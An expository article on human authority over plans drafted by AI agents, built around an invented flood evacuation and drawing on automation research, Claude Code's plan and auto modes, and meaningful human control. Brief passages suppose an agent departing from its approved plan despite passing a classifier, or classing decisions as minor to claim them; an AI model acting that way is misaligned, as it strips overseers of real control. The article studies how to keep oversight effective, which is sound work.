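# Keeping human authority over plans drafted by AI

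## What it means to have authority over a plan a machine drafted

Human authority over a machine-drafted plan is a person's recognised right to decide whether the plan goes ahead, and to change or stop it. The subject belongs partly to planning research and partly to human factors, the study of how people work with machines. More recently it has become a concern in work on AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The central difficulty is that a person can approve a plan without controlling it. Someone who approves forty steps in two seconds has given valid approval and is responsible for the result, but the plan runs exactly as it would have without them.

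*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working repeatedly with AI agents, starts from the problem that a user may keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to details that need human judgement. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use the same point to criticise current policy. They argue that regulators and companies have converged on human oversight as the remedy for agents' mistakes, but that having an overseer present does not make the oversight reliable.

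### From remote control to plan mode

Engineers first met the problem in remotely operated machines. Under what they called supervisory control, a device with its own sensors and computer acts alone for short periods and within narrow conditions, while a person watches it, occasionally steps in and reprograms it. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed this arrangement for underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. By the 1990s, person and machine often shared a plan. *TRIPS* (Ferguson and Allen, 1999) described a planning assistant at the University of Rochester that worked with its user through speech and graphical displays; in one scenario, the two planned the evacuation of the island of Pacifica ahead of a hurricane. Users in any reasonably complex domain could not state their goals fully at the start and kept finding new constraints,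 so they and the system had to refine the plan together. Planning from scratch was therefore not the most important part of the system. The coding agents of the 2020s write a full draft first. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code has a plan mode in which the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan, while the software normally blocks edits to the source code until the user approves.

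### An invented evacuation

The following example is invented and will come up again. A town has to move 9,000 people before a flood, and an AI agent has drafted the plan. The people live in three districts of 4,200, 2,800 and 2,000. Three shelters hold 4,000, 3,500 and 2,500 people, or 10,000 in total. The town has 60 buses with 50 seats each. A round trip takes 90 minutes, and the route crosses a bridge that closes after 6 hours. The full fleet can move 3,000 people per round, so the agent schedules 180 bus runs in three rounds, which take 4.5 hours.

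The arithmetic is correct, and an emergency manager who checks it might well sign. But the totals don't show two problems that follow from the same figures. The largest district has 200 more people than the largest shelter has places, so the plan must split that district, and somebody has to choose who goes elsewhere. The schedule also has no spare seats, since 180 runs of 50 people come to exactly 9,000. If one bus fails before the start, the other 59 carry 8,850 people in three rounds. The last 150 need a fourth round, which ends at the 6-hour mark, just as the bridge closes. A manager who has seen only "9,000 people, 4.5 hours" has no reason to ask for spare buses.

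### Authority, ability, responsibility and control

A plan here is a set of intended actions, with their order, resources and conditions, drawn up before anyone acts. Military and emergency staffs call a candidate plan a course of action. Authority is the recognised right to decide which plan people or machines carry out, and to change or stop it. Ability is the knowledge and skill to make a good plan, or at least to tell a good one from a bad one. Responsibility is the duty to answer for what happens. Effective control means being able to exercise authority in practice, by understanding the plan, changing it in time, and having people or machines carry out the decision.

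In the evacuation, authority, expertise, accountability and influence can belong to different parties. The emergency manager has the authority. A dispatcher who has driven the route for twenty years may be the best judge of whether a round trip takes 90 minutes in heavy rain, but doesn't get to decide. The mayor answers to the town afterwards. The agent has no authority, but it may still have settled most of what will happen, because its draft sets which district leaves first and nobody has time to redo it.

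An agent's ability does not entitle it to authority, but the two are easy to confuse, and the confusion matters more as agents get better. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats this as a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. So if the agent drafts evacuation plans better than any planner in the town, the town has a good reason to use its drafts. Whether the town should also drop the manager's veto depends on who would notice an error and who would answer for it.

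Initiative is a separate concept. Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, describe mixed initiative as a flexible strategy in which each party, human or computer, contributes what it is best suited to at the most appropriate time. Jiang and Arkin, in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the term to a 1970 teaching program that held a dialogue with students, and find no consensus on its meaning. They call an initiative mixed only when each member of the team may intervene and seize control of it. They criticise many robot systems as one-sided because the human can take over from the robot but not vice versa.

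That standard would abolish human authority if it applied to the final decision, since the agent could overrule the manager, but not if it applied only to drafting. Mixed-initiative planning here therefore means planning in which both person and machine can propose, change or question parts of one shared plan. Authority is a separate matter of who decides which version goes ahead. Jiang and Arkin divide a mission into goal setting, planning and execution, and ask in which of these both sides can take the initiative. If the manager alone sets the goal, the manager and agent both work on the plan, and dispatch software alone sends out the buses, the manager and agent share only the planning phase.

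### Ten levels and four stages

A level of automation is a grade describing how much of a task the machine does and what say the person keeps. The best-known scale is the one that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for undersea work. In paraphrase:

1. The person does the whole job and gives the computer only the finished decision to implement.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person is free to ignore.
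4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if it decides that the person should know.
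10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to mention it.

Software that drafts an evacuation plan for approval is at level 4 if town staff read the draft and dispatch the buses themselves, and at level 5 if the software dispatches the buses once the manager approves. The step to level 6 is larger than it looks, because the buses then leave unless the manager objects, and a manager who is busy on the phone has in effect agreed. When Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the scale in 2000, they changed the time a person at level 6 has to stop the action from "plenty" to "restricted".

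The level can also change during a task. Automation is called adaptive when the machine changes the division of work and adaptable when the person does. An agent that moved itself from level 5 to level 6 whenever the manager seemed overloaded would be adaptive, and it would reduce the manager's say when the manager was least likely to notice.

The scale has two weaknesses when applied to plans. It grades a single action, while one approval of the evacuation plan covers 180 bus runs and every choice behind them. It also doesn't account for editing. Feng and colleagues come closer to covering editing because they sort agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. When the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly, adding or deleting steps and keeping some tasks for themselves. When the user is a consultant, the agent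 also drafts a plan, but the user describes the changes and the agent regenerates it, and the user may have no way to take over the work. Both arrangements could count as level 5, although the user has much more control in the first.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also dropped the idea that one number could describe a whole system. They split a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing, acting) and let each have its own level of automation. In the evacuation, the agent gathered the district populations and the bus count, then analysed them to estimate a 90-minute round trip, probably without asking anyone. The manager comes in at the choosing stage. If the estimate came from timings on a dry road, a manager who approves the schedule also accepts the assumption that the road will be dry.

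The acting stage is a separate setting again, and Claude Code makes this visible. When the agent presents its plan, the user can send it back for more planning, approve it and then review each edit by hand, or approve it and switch to what Anthropic calls auto mode, in which a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. The plan and the approval can be identical in the last two cases. So "drafts a plan for approval" describes one stage out of four, with a high level of automation usually behind it and almost any level in front of it. (Which level works best for which decision is a matter for experiment.)

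### Bainbridge's argument

The classic case for doubting that a human supervisor controls an automated system is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial process control with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge argues that a designer who considers operators unreliable automates everything possible and leaves them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, but they fall into two categories, checking that the automatic system works and taking over (or calling someone who can) when it does not.

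Taking over requires skill, and skill deteriorates without use. A formerly expert operator who has been watching an automated process may now be inexperienced. Yet something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator steps in, so taking over requires more skill than average. Knowledge of the process also deteriorates, because people retrieve best what they use often and acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting on the process and seeing the result. Losing ability through lack of practice, or never acquiring it, is called deskilling. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence of similar skill loss among people who rely on AI.

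An operator in charge of a process keeps a mental picture of it, made up of predictions and decisions about what comes next. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to step in quickly has no such picture and must act on minimal information.

Having a person watch the machine does not work well either. Vigilance studies found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Bainbridge remarks that making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

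A plant installs a computer to make decisions because it decides faster than the operator and takes more into account, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge at some "meta-level" whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how the operator should judge them. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" and argues that if a person must monitor the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a pace that the person can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.

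Not all of this carries over to a written plan. The half-hour limit applies to watching a display, whereas a draft plan stays still and the manager can read it before any bus leaves. Some properties of a plan are far easier to check than to produce. Anyone can confirm that no shelter is over capacity, and a simple separate program can do it for a thousand shelters, so "impossible" is too strong there. The argument is strongest for judgements that no such check covers, such as whether residents will board when told to or whether the road will clog. Those judgements depend on the local knowledge that Bainbridge expects to fade. They also leave the most room for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. The vigilance problem returns in full once the buses are moving.

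The experiments that Bainbridge reviewed had mixed results. In one, pilots reported planning less deeply under autopilot when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. In another, which its author had presented only as a talk, operators performed worse with computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. This is a problem for anyone who wants approvers to check thoroughly, since a thorough check may take as much effort as doing the work.

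### Four conditions of effective control

Approving a plan amounts to controlling it when the person understands the plan, can change it, and has time to do so, and when execution follows their decision.

Understanding here means plan comprehension, or knowing what a plan will do, what it assumes and where it could fail, as shown by a test and not only by self-report. A fair test would be to ask the emergency manager what happens if one bus breaks down. Comprehension does not require redoing the work. Mayors have always signed plans from human staff without recomputing them, but a mayor who is puzzled by a human planner's schedule can ask about it and expect a usable answer. A usable answer is less certain from an AI agent. Mitchell and colleagues observe that even the question of why an agent changed its plan can be unanswerable in practice. They add that an approver has to judge each decision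 as an expert would while tracking the agent's goals, current state and earlier actions, which current interfaces do not support.

Being able to change a plan gives a person more control than only being able to refuse it. Claude Code, for example, lets the user open the draft in a text editor and rewrite it before the agent proceeds. If the manager could only accept or reject the whole evacuation plan, and had no alternative, rejecting it would mean leaving 9,000 people where they are. The right to refuse would give the manager very little control, because nobody could sanely use it.

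Time is the first condition to run short in an emergency. Bainbridge concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers but are less effective under time pressure. The evacuation has 90 minutes to spare, exactly enough for one extra round of buses. If the manager studies the draft for half an hour before any buses leave, only an hour remains, which is too short for the fourth round that would rescue 150 people after a breakdown. A careful review would show that the town needs the full 90 minutes, but the review itself would use up some of them. The town could avoid this trade-off by preparing the plan before the flood season, or by sending out the bus runs that any sensible plan would include while the manager reads the rest.

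A machine may not follow its plan even when the approver has done everything right. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, a shortcut that saves effort but is sometimes wrong. A plan is more than a forecast because it contains commitments, such as steps, limits or checks, that bind the machine or the person once the plan is approved. "No shelter above capacity" is a commitment only if the dispatch software refuses the 4,001st arrival. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier blocks actions that escalate beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or appear driven by hostile content. An agent could pass all of those tests and still depart from the approved steps, and Anthropic warns against using the mode to replace review of sensitive operations.

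The four conditions can hold on the day a town adopts its planning agent and fail two years later, even if nobody's job description changes. Because the drafts are usually good, the manager reads them faster and staff stop keeping a second plan. The dispatcher who used to object retires. Authority drift is this gradual shift of effective control from person to machine, which nobody decided on. Records of approval will not reveal it, since the signatures look the same throughout. A seeded fault, a known error placed in a draft to see whether the reviewer catches it, might. For instance, the draft could assign all 4,200 people of the largest district to the shelter with 4,000 places.

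## Deciding which planning decisions the machine may take

The evacuation schedule involves many separate decisions: which roads count as usable, how long a round trip takes, which schedules are worth comparing, which one to adopt and when each bus leaves. A town can give some of these decisions to the agent and keep the rest. The agent can work faster and compare more schedules than a person can, but the manager knows things about the town that nobody has entered into the system, has to take over if the agent fails, and must explain the result afterwards. Experiments since the 1990s have roughly measured some of these advantages and drawbacks, though mostly in tasks much simpler than planning an evacuation.

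### Sharing out the parts of the work

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, divided control work into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They defined ten combinations by giving each function to the person, the computer or both. In "batch processing", the person generates the options and selects one, and the computer carries it out. In "rigid system", the computer generates the options and the person can only pick from them.

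Thirty students tried these combinations in a simulation. Coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds, and the students had to eliminate them before they arrived. There were too many to catch, so the students needed a strategy. They eliminated the most boxes when they made the strategy themselves and the computer helped to carry it out. They eliminated fewer when they and the computer generated strategies jointly. Kaber and Endsley suggest that generating options may have overloaded the students. It made no significant difference whether the student, the computer or both selected the strategy.

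Eliminating boxes takes seconds, so the loss from joint strategy-making may not carry over to a plan that takes hours. The result is still evidence against the assumption that more human involvement is better at every point. A manager who sketches schedules alongside the agent has less time to examine the finished ones. The result on selection is more encouraging for human authority, since keeping the choice with the person caused no measurable loss. However, an experiment with 30 students could easily miss a small loss.

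Keeping the final decision may help people pay attention. *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) compared full automation with a setup in which the computer found and identified a target but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. The pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept that decision.

### What happens when the automation fails

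An operator who has handed over most of a task is "out of the loop". The main worry is loss of situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports an experiment that automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules, and then made the program fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure. Their awareness depended on how much control they had before it, and Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A person choosing a route has to think about where each road leads, but can accept a suggested one just by finding nothing wrong with it.

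Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments of this kind in a 2014 meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA). The team calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between the degree of automation and the results. On average, more automation went with better routine performance (0.51) and somewhat lower workload (−0.24). It also went with lower situation awareness (−0.29) and with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). For the Endsley and Kiris experiment alone, the last two correlations were both −0.84. The team calls this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended the meta-analysis against criticism in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020).

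The results behind the averages varied widely. Of the 11 experiments that measured situation awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose.

The result closest to planning comes from six experiments that compared systems that analyse information with systems that choose actions. An agent that drafts a whole schedule is well past the boundary between the two. Crossing that boundary had a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a breakdown, but this is weak evidence because only two of the six experiments measured that performance.

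The failure a planner should fear most is a plausible schedule based on a wrong travel time, because nobody would know that they needed to step in. If the town's agent crashes, everybody knows that someone must do the schedule by hand. The −0.34 measures how well people cope with a crash, so it is at best indirect evidence about how well they notice a bad draft.

### Whether levels of automation help a designer

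Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in realistic simulators, think the whole approach has failed. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they point out that 14 of the 18 experiments tested students. In the other four, routine performance rose with automation in one experiment, fell in one and stayed the same in two. They doubt that results from tasks a student can learn in a few hours predict anything about a control room.

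They also report that practitioners have tried levels of automation and given them up. Several airlines wrote policies that ranked cockpit automation on a simple scale, then dropped the scale because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight-management computer in ways that can't be ranked in a single order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. Designers of highly automated nuclear plants had questions that the levels did not address, such as whether a crew should deal with many automated agents or with one that represents the others.

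Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own test, described in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed nuclear crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator at different degrees of automation. Situation awareness went up with more automation, and performance on failures did not get worse.

Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. A valve in the simulated plant failed while the software that guided the crews kept working, and better guidance ought to help people deal with a broken valve. Awareness was measured by asking which plant readings were important, which a well-trained operator may know without knowing the current readings. The study did not measure routine performance and had only eight crews in each condition, possibly too few to detect a difference. The crews' own ratings of how far out of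 the loop they felt did follow the predicted pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in a rejoinder, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

The objection about the valve seems right, and it greatly weakens the nuclear result as a refutation. But evidence from real workplaces is still missing, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open. Wickens (2017) argues in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can make it useful in design. A town choosing how to use a planning agent can use the levels to describe what the agent does with a particular decision, but can't rely on them to predict that, say, level 5 will keep the town's manager alert.

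### Fixed, adaptive and adaptable division

Under a fixed division, the same party makes the same decisions throughout. Everyone can learn the division, so they always know who is responsible for the bus order. But the division stays the same even when the manager is overwhelmed, or has had nothing to do for an hour and has stopped paying attention. Two approaches are meant to address this: adaptive automation, in which the machine changes the division, and adaptable automation, in which the person does.

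Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a small version of adaptive task allocation. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while watching an automated engine display for faults, over three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, the system gave the engine task back to some of them for 10 minutes and then automated it again. One group all got the task back on schedule, while in another group only people who had been monitoring poorly did. Both methods improved monitoring, so doing a task briefly can make someone better at supervising its automation, at least shortly afterwards.

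An adaptive system needs something to trigger the change, and designers have tried four kinds of trigger:

- **Events.** The division changes when something specified in advance happens, for example when the river reaches a certain height. People can predict the change, but it comes whether or not the manager needs help.
- **Workload.** The system estimates how busy the person is, perhaps from the number of open requests. The estimate can be wrong, since ten routine requests may be easier than one hard one.
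- **Performance.** The system takes over, or hands work back, when the person's results fall below a threshold. This suits fault detection, where the right answer is known. In planning, nobody has the right answer with which to compare the manager's choice.
- **Physiological signals.** The system infers strain from measures such as heart rate or pupil size.

Lagu's *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems* compared heart rate with performance as triggers for reallocating functions, and handing over a complete function with handing over part of it. Hilburn's *Dynamic Decision Aiding* found physiological evidence that shifting tasks between person and machine can keep workload manageable. But under heavy traffic, people's pupils were about the same size whether they worked manually throughout or had automation throughout, possibly because pupil size had reached its ceiling. If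 so, pupil size can't distinguish between degrees of strain when strain is high, which is when an adaptive system would most need it to.

### Who may change the division

Adaptable automation keeps authority with the manager, who decides what to hand over and when to take it back. Making these decisions adds work when the manager is busiest. Adaptive automation removes that work, but it lets the agent reduce the manager's authority based on its own estimate of the manager's condition.

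The engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki gave the best-known argument for sometimes letting the machine decide. Inagaki distinguishes sharing control, where person and machine work on a task together, from trading it, where one hands the task to the other. The main example is an aircraft whose engine fails during take-off, just before it reaches the speed above which it can no longer stop on the runway. The crew may not have time to judge whether to brake or continue. Inagaki concludes that neither the crew nor the machine should always have the authority to decide, and that the machine should have it when a person has too little time to decide well.

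This is persuasive for take-offs, and there are similar moments in an evacuation. That doesn't mean the machine should choose its own standard for deciding when such a moment has come. A manager can write the rule beforehand, for example, that if the water reaches a certain mark on the bridge, the software stops sending buses across and immediately tells the manager. The machine then acts on its own, but a person has decided when it acts and what happens next. Event triggers suit this approach because a manager can read and check them. A trigger based on pupil size would be much harder to approve meaningfully.

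*Integrating human factors in the design of intelligent systems* (Debernard, Guiost and colleagues, 2009) describes an earlier French experiment with a tool for air traffic controllers. The tool could resolve simple conflicts, in which two aircraft were on course to come too close. The system divided the conflicts between controller and tool, and the tool handled its share from detection to the final instruction. Overall workload fell and control seemed to improve, but controllers had limited trust in the tool and wanted to be able to take back conflicts they had already given it. The tool also followed its own strategy, which could get in the way of a controller who wanted to solve the conflict differently, for instance by taking a third aircraft into account.

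Debernard and colleagues therefore designed a successor around delegation. The controller supplies the strategy, and the tool works out a trajectory that follows it. They found a difficulty with this too, because a controller often has no definite strategy at the start and develops one gradually by adding constraints as the situation becomes clearer.

Language-model agents raise the question again because they can reorganise their own work. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, describe programs built as a network of agents, tools, data sources and checkpoints at which work pauses for a person. Agents can change the network while it runs if the program's specification permits it. The specification also sets a "behavioral envelope", the limits on what the program may do and how it may change. Separate software enforces those limits, so safety does not depend on agents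 restraining themselves. The town's agent, for example, could add a second agent to schedule ambulances only if the envelope allowed it. Luo and Leon-Garcia have built a prototype that demonstrates the main mechanisms, but a prototype can't show whether the people who write such envelopes can foresee what they need to forbid.

### A field trial of approving and supervising

Most of this research studied one person at a screen. *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2016) tested two ways of dividing planning work with whole teams outdoors. Players with phones ran around a university campus rescuing virtual targets from a spreading radioactive cloud. Each target needed two players with particular roles, such as medic or soldier, and a planning agent worked out who should pair up and where they should go. Coordinators at a headquarters could see the cloud, but the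 players could not.

In the "on-the-loop" trial, the agent sent its instructions directly to the players, and headquarters could only watch and send text messages. In the "in-the-loop" trial, headquarters decided when to request a plan, could edit it, and had to approve it before players saw it. Each trial had two game sessions.

| | On the loop | In the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments sent to players | 51 | 39 |
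| Accepted by players | 24 (47%) | 30 (77%) |
| Completed | 21 (about 41%) | 28 (72%) |
| Share of targets rescued | 71.8% | 70% |

The middle rows favor approval, but the last row shows that the teams rescued about as many targets without it. With approval, headquarters sent out fewer assignments, and more of those worked, so there was less wasted effort and confusion among the players. That benefit may not come from approval alone, because different people took part in the two trials, and Fischer and colleagues had also improved the phone display, which now showed each assignment on a map.

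The trials do show what people contributed. The agent tried to minimise travelling distance and did not penalise breaking up a pair. In the on-the-loop trial, players followed 21 of 23 instructions that kept an existing pair together, but only half of those that required a new pair after a finished task and 22% of those that interrupted a task. The coordinators were supervisors in title but had very little effective control, since players acted on only 5 of their 16 instructions. Once coordinators had an editing screen and a button for telling the agent to keep an assignment, they could prevent interruptions to tasks before the instructions reached players.

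### When the machine plans better than the reviewer

Having a manager review an agent's plans is easiest to justify when the manager plans at least as well as the agent, and much harder when the agent's plans are better than any the manager could make. The second case is now a realistic prospect for scheduling and routing.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise.

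Approving a plan is a decision task, so a manager who reviews a superior agent's plans can make the results worse. Suppose that 95 of the agent's 100 schedules are good. The manager corrects 2 of the 5 bad ones but mistakenly spoils 10% of the good ones. That leaves 87.5 good schedules on average, compared with 95 if the manager had approved them all unread. To break even, the manager could spoil no more than about 2% of the good schedules.

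The calculation changes if one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose that missing a bad schedule strands people, while spoiling a good one causes a delay that does a tenth of the harm. Then the 2 catches prevent as much harm as 20 spoiled schedules would cause, and the manager has spoiled only 9.5. Review is worthwhile again, although the manager is still the worse planner. The decision to keep review therefore depends on what kinds of errors the manager and the machine each make and how much harm those errors do, as well as on which of them plans better overall.

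It also matters why a reviewer overrides the machine. In one episode that Fischer and colleagues recorded, the agent tried to reassign two players because they had not both pressed "accept". The coordinator saw on the map that they were already walking towards their target, told the agent to keep the assignment, and got a better plan. In another, a coordinator replaced three of the four assignments in the agent's opening plan with targets close to the radioactive cloud. Two players "died", and the team completed only one of the three. The first coordinator used a fact that the agent lacked, while the second replaced the agent's calculation with a hunch about strategy, the kind of problem the agent was better at. Two episodes are weak evidence, but they suggest a sensible default. The plan should change if a reviewer knows that a road is blocked, but if the reviewer only feels that a different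 order of buses would be faster, the agent can calculate both.

All of this assumes that everyone agrees on what a good plan is, as did the experiments in the meta-analysis, which scored people against a standard. In planning, people often disagree about that. Somebody has to choose the 200 people who will not fit in the largest shelter, and an agent that minimises driving time will pick those it can move with the least driving, who might be the residents of a nursing home next to the main road. Skill at scheduling can't settle whether saving ten minutes justifies splitting the home from the rest of its district. That depends on what the plan should achieve, and the manager's claim to decide it comes from holding public office and answering to the people affected. A better planner can tell the manager exactly what would be lost with each choice, but is no more entitled to choose.

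The line between ends and means is not always visible in advance. The manager may never have thought about the nursing home until a draft moved it, just as Debernard and colleagues' controllers found their strategy while working on the problem. So the manager has good reason to look at drafts even when the agent is the better scheduler, to check whether a schedule settles a question of ends that the town never considered. But where a choice involves only means, the agent is better, and errors do little harm, a town that insists on human review of every route will probably get worse routes.

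### A rule for sorting the decisions

These considerations suggest three questions for sorting decisions. Does the decision depend on values, so that informed people could disagree about it without any of them being mistaken? How much harm would a wrong answer do? Can the town reverse the decision before the harm happens?

If values are involved, a person decides, preferably before the agent drafts anything, and the agent supplies options and their consequences. If they are not, the agent may decide whatever is cheap or easily reversed, and should keep a record. A decision that is both harmful if wrong and hard to reverse needs a person's approval. Where there will be no time for approval, the person sets the condition beforehand and the machine applies it. For the evacuation, the rule gives something like this:

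| Decision | Values? | Harm if wrong | Reversible? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which 200 people go to another shelter | Yes | High | Hardly, once families are apart | Manager, before drafting |
| Order of streets within a district | Rarely | Low | Until the buses leave | Agent, with a record |
| Detour around a blocked road | No | Usually low | Yes, for a few minutes' delay | Agent, which reports it |
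| Full schedule for the fleet | Partly | High | Less and less as time passes | Agent drafts, manager approves |
| When to stop using the bridge | Yes, drivers' risk against residents' | High | No | Manager sets the water level, software applies it |

The agent should not sort the decisions itself, since it could then give itself any decision by calling it minor. Someone also has to sort them again as conditions change. The plan leaves time for one spare round of buses before the bridge closes. If the whole fleet goes to the wrong place in the first round, the town can recover by using the spare round. If a second round goes wrong, 3,000 people stay behind. An order to the fleet that is reversible at the start is therefore irreversible 90 minutes later if the spare round is gone. A manager could let the agent dispatch buses freely while the spare round remains and require approval after that.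 This is an adaptive division with a trigger that a person chose and can check.

Recent proposals for autonomy levels in AI agents mostly work at a coarser scale. Feng and colleagues define five user roles, from operator to observer, and suggest that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may run. Such a certificate could stop a town from buying an agent that allows no approval at all. But within a single plan the manager should be something like an operator for the 200 people, an approver for the fleet schedule and an observer for detours, so one level for the whole agent would be too strict for some decisions and too lax for others. Luo and Leon-Garcia's envelope is closer to what the rule requires, because the people who write it can attach permissions and human checkpoints to particular parts of the work, though they still have to work out which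 parts need a checkpoint.

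## Naming the approver and giving them the power to refuse

The sorting rule leaves the most important decisions to "the manager", but a flood can arrive while the emergency manager is asleep and a duty officer is running the control room. If the town has never said who approves the schedule, whoever is at the screen will do it, and they may not know whether they are allowed to reject the draft. Approving it is then safer for them, because people rarely have to explain why they followed the plan.

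The town needs to name an approver and give that person a mandate, meaning a right to refuse that everyone else involved accepts. The approver also has to know enough to find a reason for refusing and have time to look for one. They need standing too, so that a mayor in a hurry can't talk them out of a refusal or punish them for it later. Naming one person also helps the rest of the staff, because a dispatcher who thinks 90 minutes is too short for a round trip in heavy rain will know whom to tell.

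### Matching responsibility to authority and ability

Engineers working on highly automated cars have argued that these things must fit together in a particular order. They define ability broadly, so that it includes time, tools and staff as well as skill. Nobody should have authority over more of a task than they are able to handle, and nobody should be responsible for more of it than they have authority over:

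responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Suppose the duty officer must sign the evacuation schedule but only the mayor may cancel it. The officer then has more responsibility than authority. If the officer notices that the schedule has no spare seats and the mayor doesn't answer the phone, the officer can only sign a plan they believe is wrong, which exposes them to blame without improving the plan.

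Now suppose the officer has the authority to cancel the schedule, but started the job last month and has four minutes to read it. The officer's authority exceeds their ability to judge the schedule, so they will probably either sign whatever appears or reject it on a hunch. Rejecting a sound schedule can do as much damage as approving a bad one, because an hour of rework uses up most of the 90 minutes the town has to spare.

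The inequality doesn't rule out an official with sweeping authority and no responsibility, such as a mayor who changes the schedule by phone and never appears in the record. The engineers partly fix this by also requiring that whoever had more control carry more of the responsibility, and they hold the people behind a machine responsible for its share. In the evacuation, those people include the firm that supplied the agent and whoever chose its travel-time data.

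The engineers also deliberately broke their own rule once. In their test vehicles, the automation could take over and brake in an emergency when the driver was too slow to react, but the driver could still override it. This gave drivers more authority than ability, which the engineers accepted because the law at the time required that drivers always be able to override the automation. A town may likewise have good democratic reasons to let an elected official keep a veto despite being a poor judge of bus schedules. It can still reduce the mismatch by improving the official's ability, for instance by seating the dispatcher next to them.

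The people who buy the software, write the job descriptions and draw up the rota settle all of this months in advance, and the duty officer cannot arrange it on the night.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the political debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners feared a responsibility gap. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes such a gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. The best-known attempt to make the phrase precise is by Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapted a theory from the free-will debate, on which people control what they do when their behaviour comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. For machines, this gives two conditions:

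- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- **Tracing.** It is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

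Tracking is easy to test on a drafted plan by changing a reason or a fact and seeing whether the plan changes. If the manager tells the agent that the residents of the nursing home must stay together, the new draft should keep them together, even if that takes longer. If the round trip turns out to take 100 minutes instead of 90, three rounds take 5 hours and still fit before the bridge closes at 6 hours, but a fourth would end 40 minutes too late. An agent that responds properly would warn the manager that there is no longer time for a spare round. An agent that only reported "9,000 people, 5 hours" would calculate correctly but fail to respond to the reason the change matters.

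Tracing responsibility takes more than a record of who signed. The town's records may show exactly who signed the schedule and when. But suppose the 90-minute estimate did come from a dry road, and the manager who signed never knew. If the buses are late, the records will identify someone who could not have known why. The person who loaded the timings may have had no idea that anyone would use them for a flood. The signature would satisfy an auditor, but the condition would still not be met, because nobody in the chain both understood the estimate and knew that they would answer for it.

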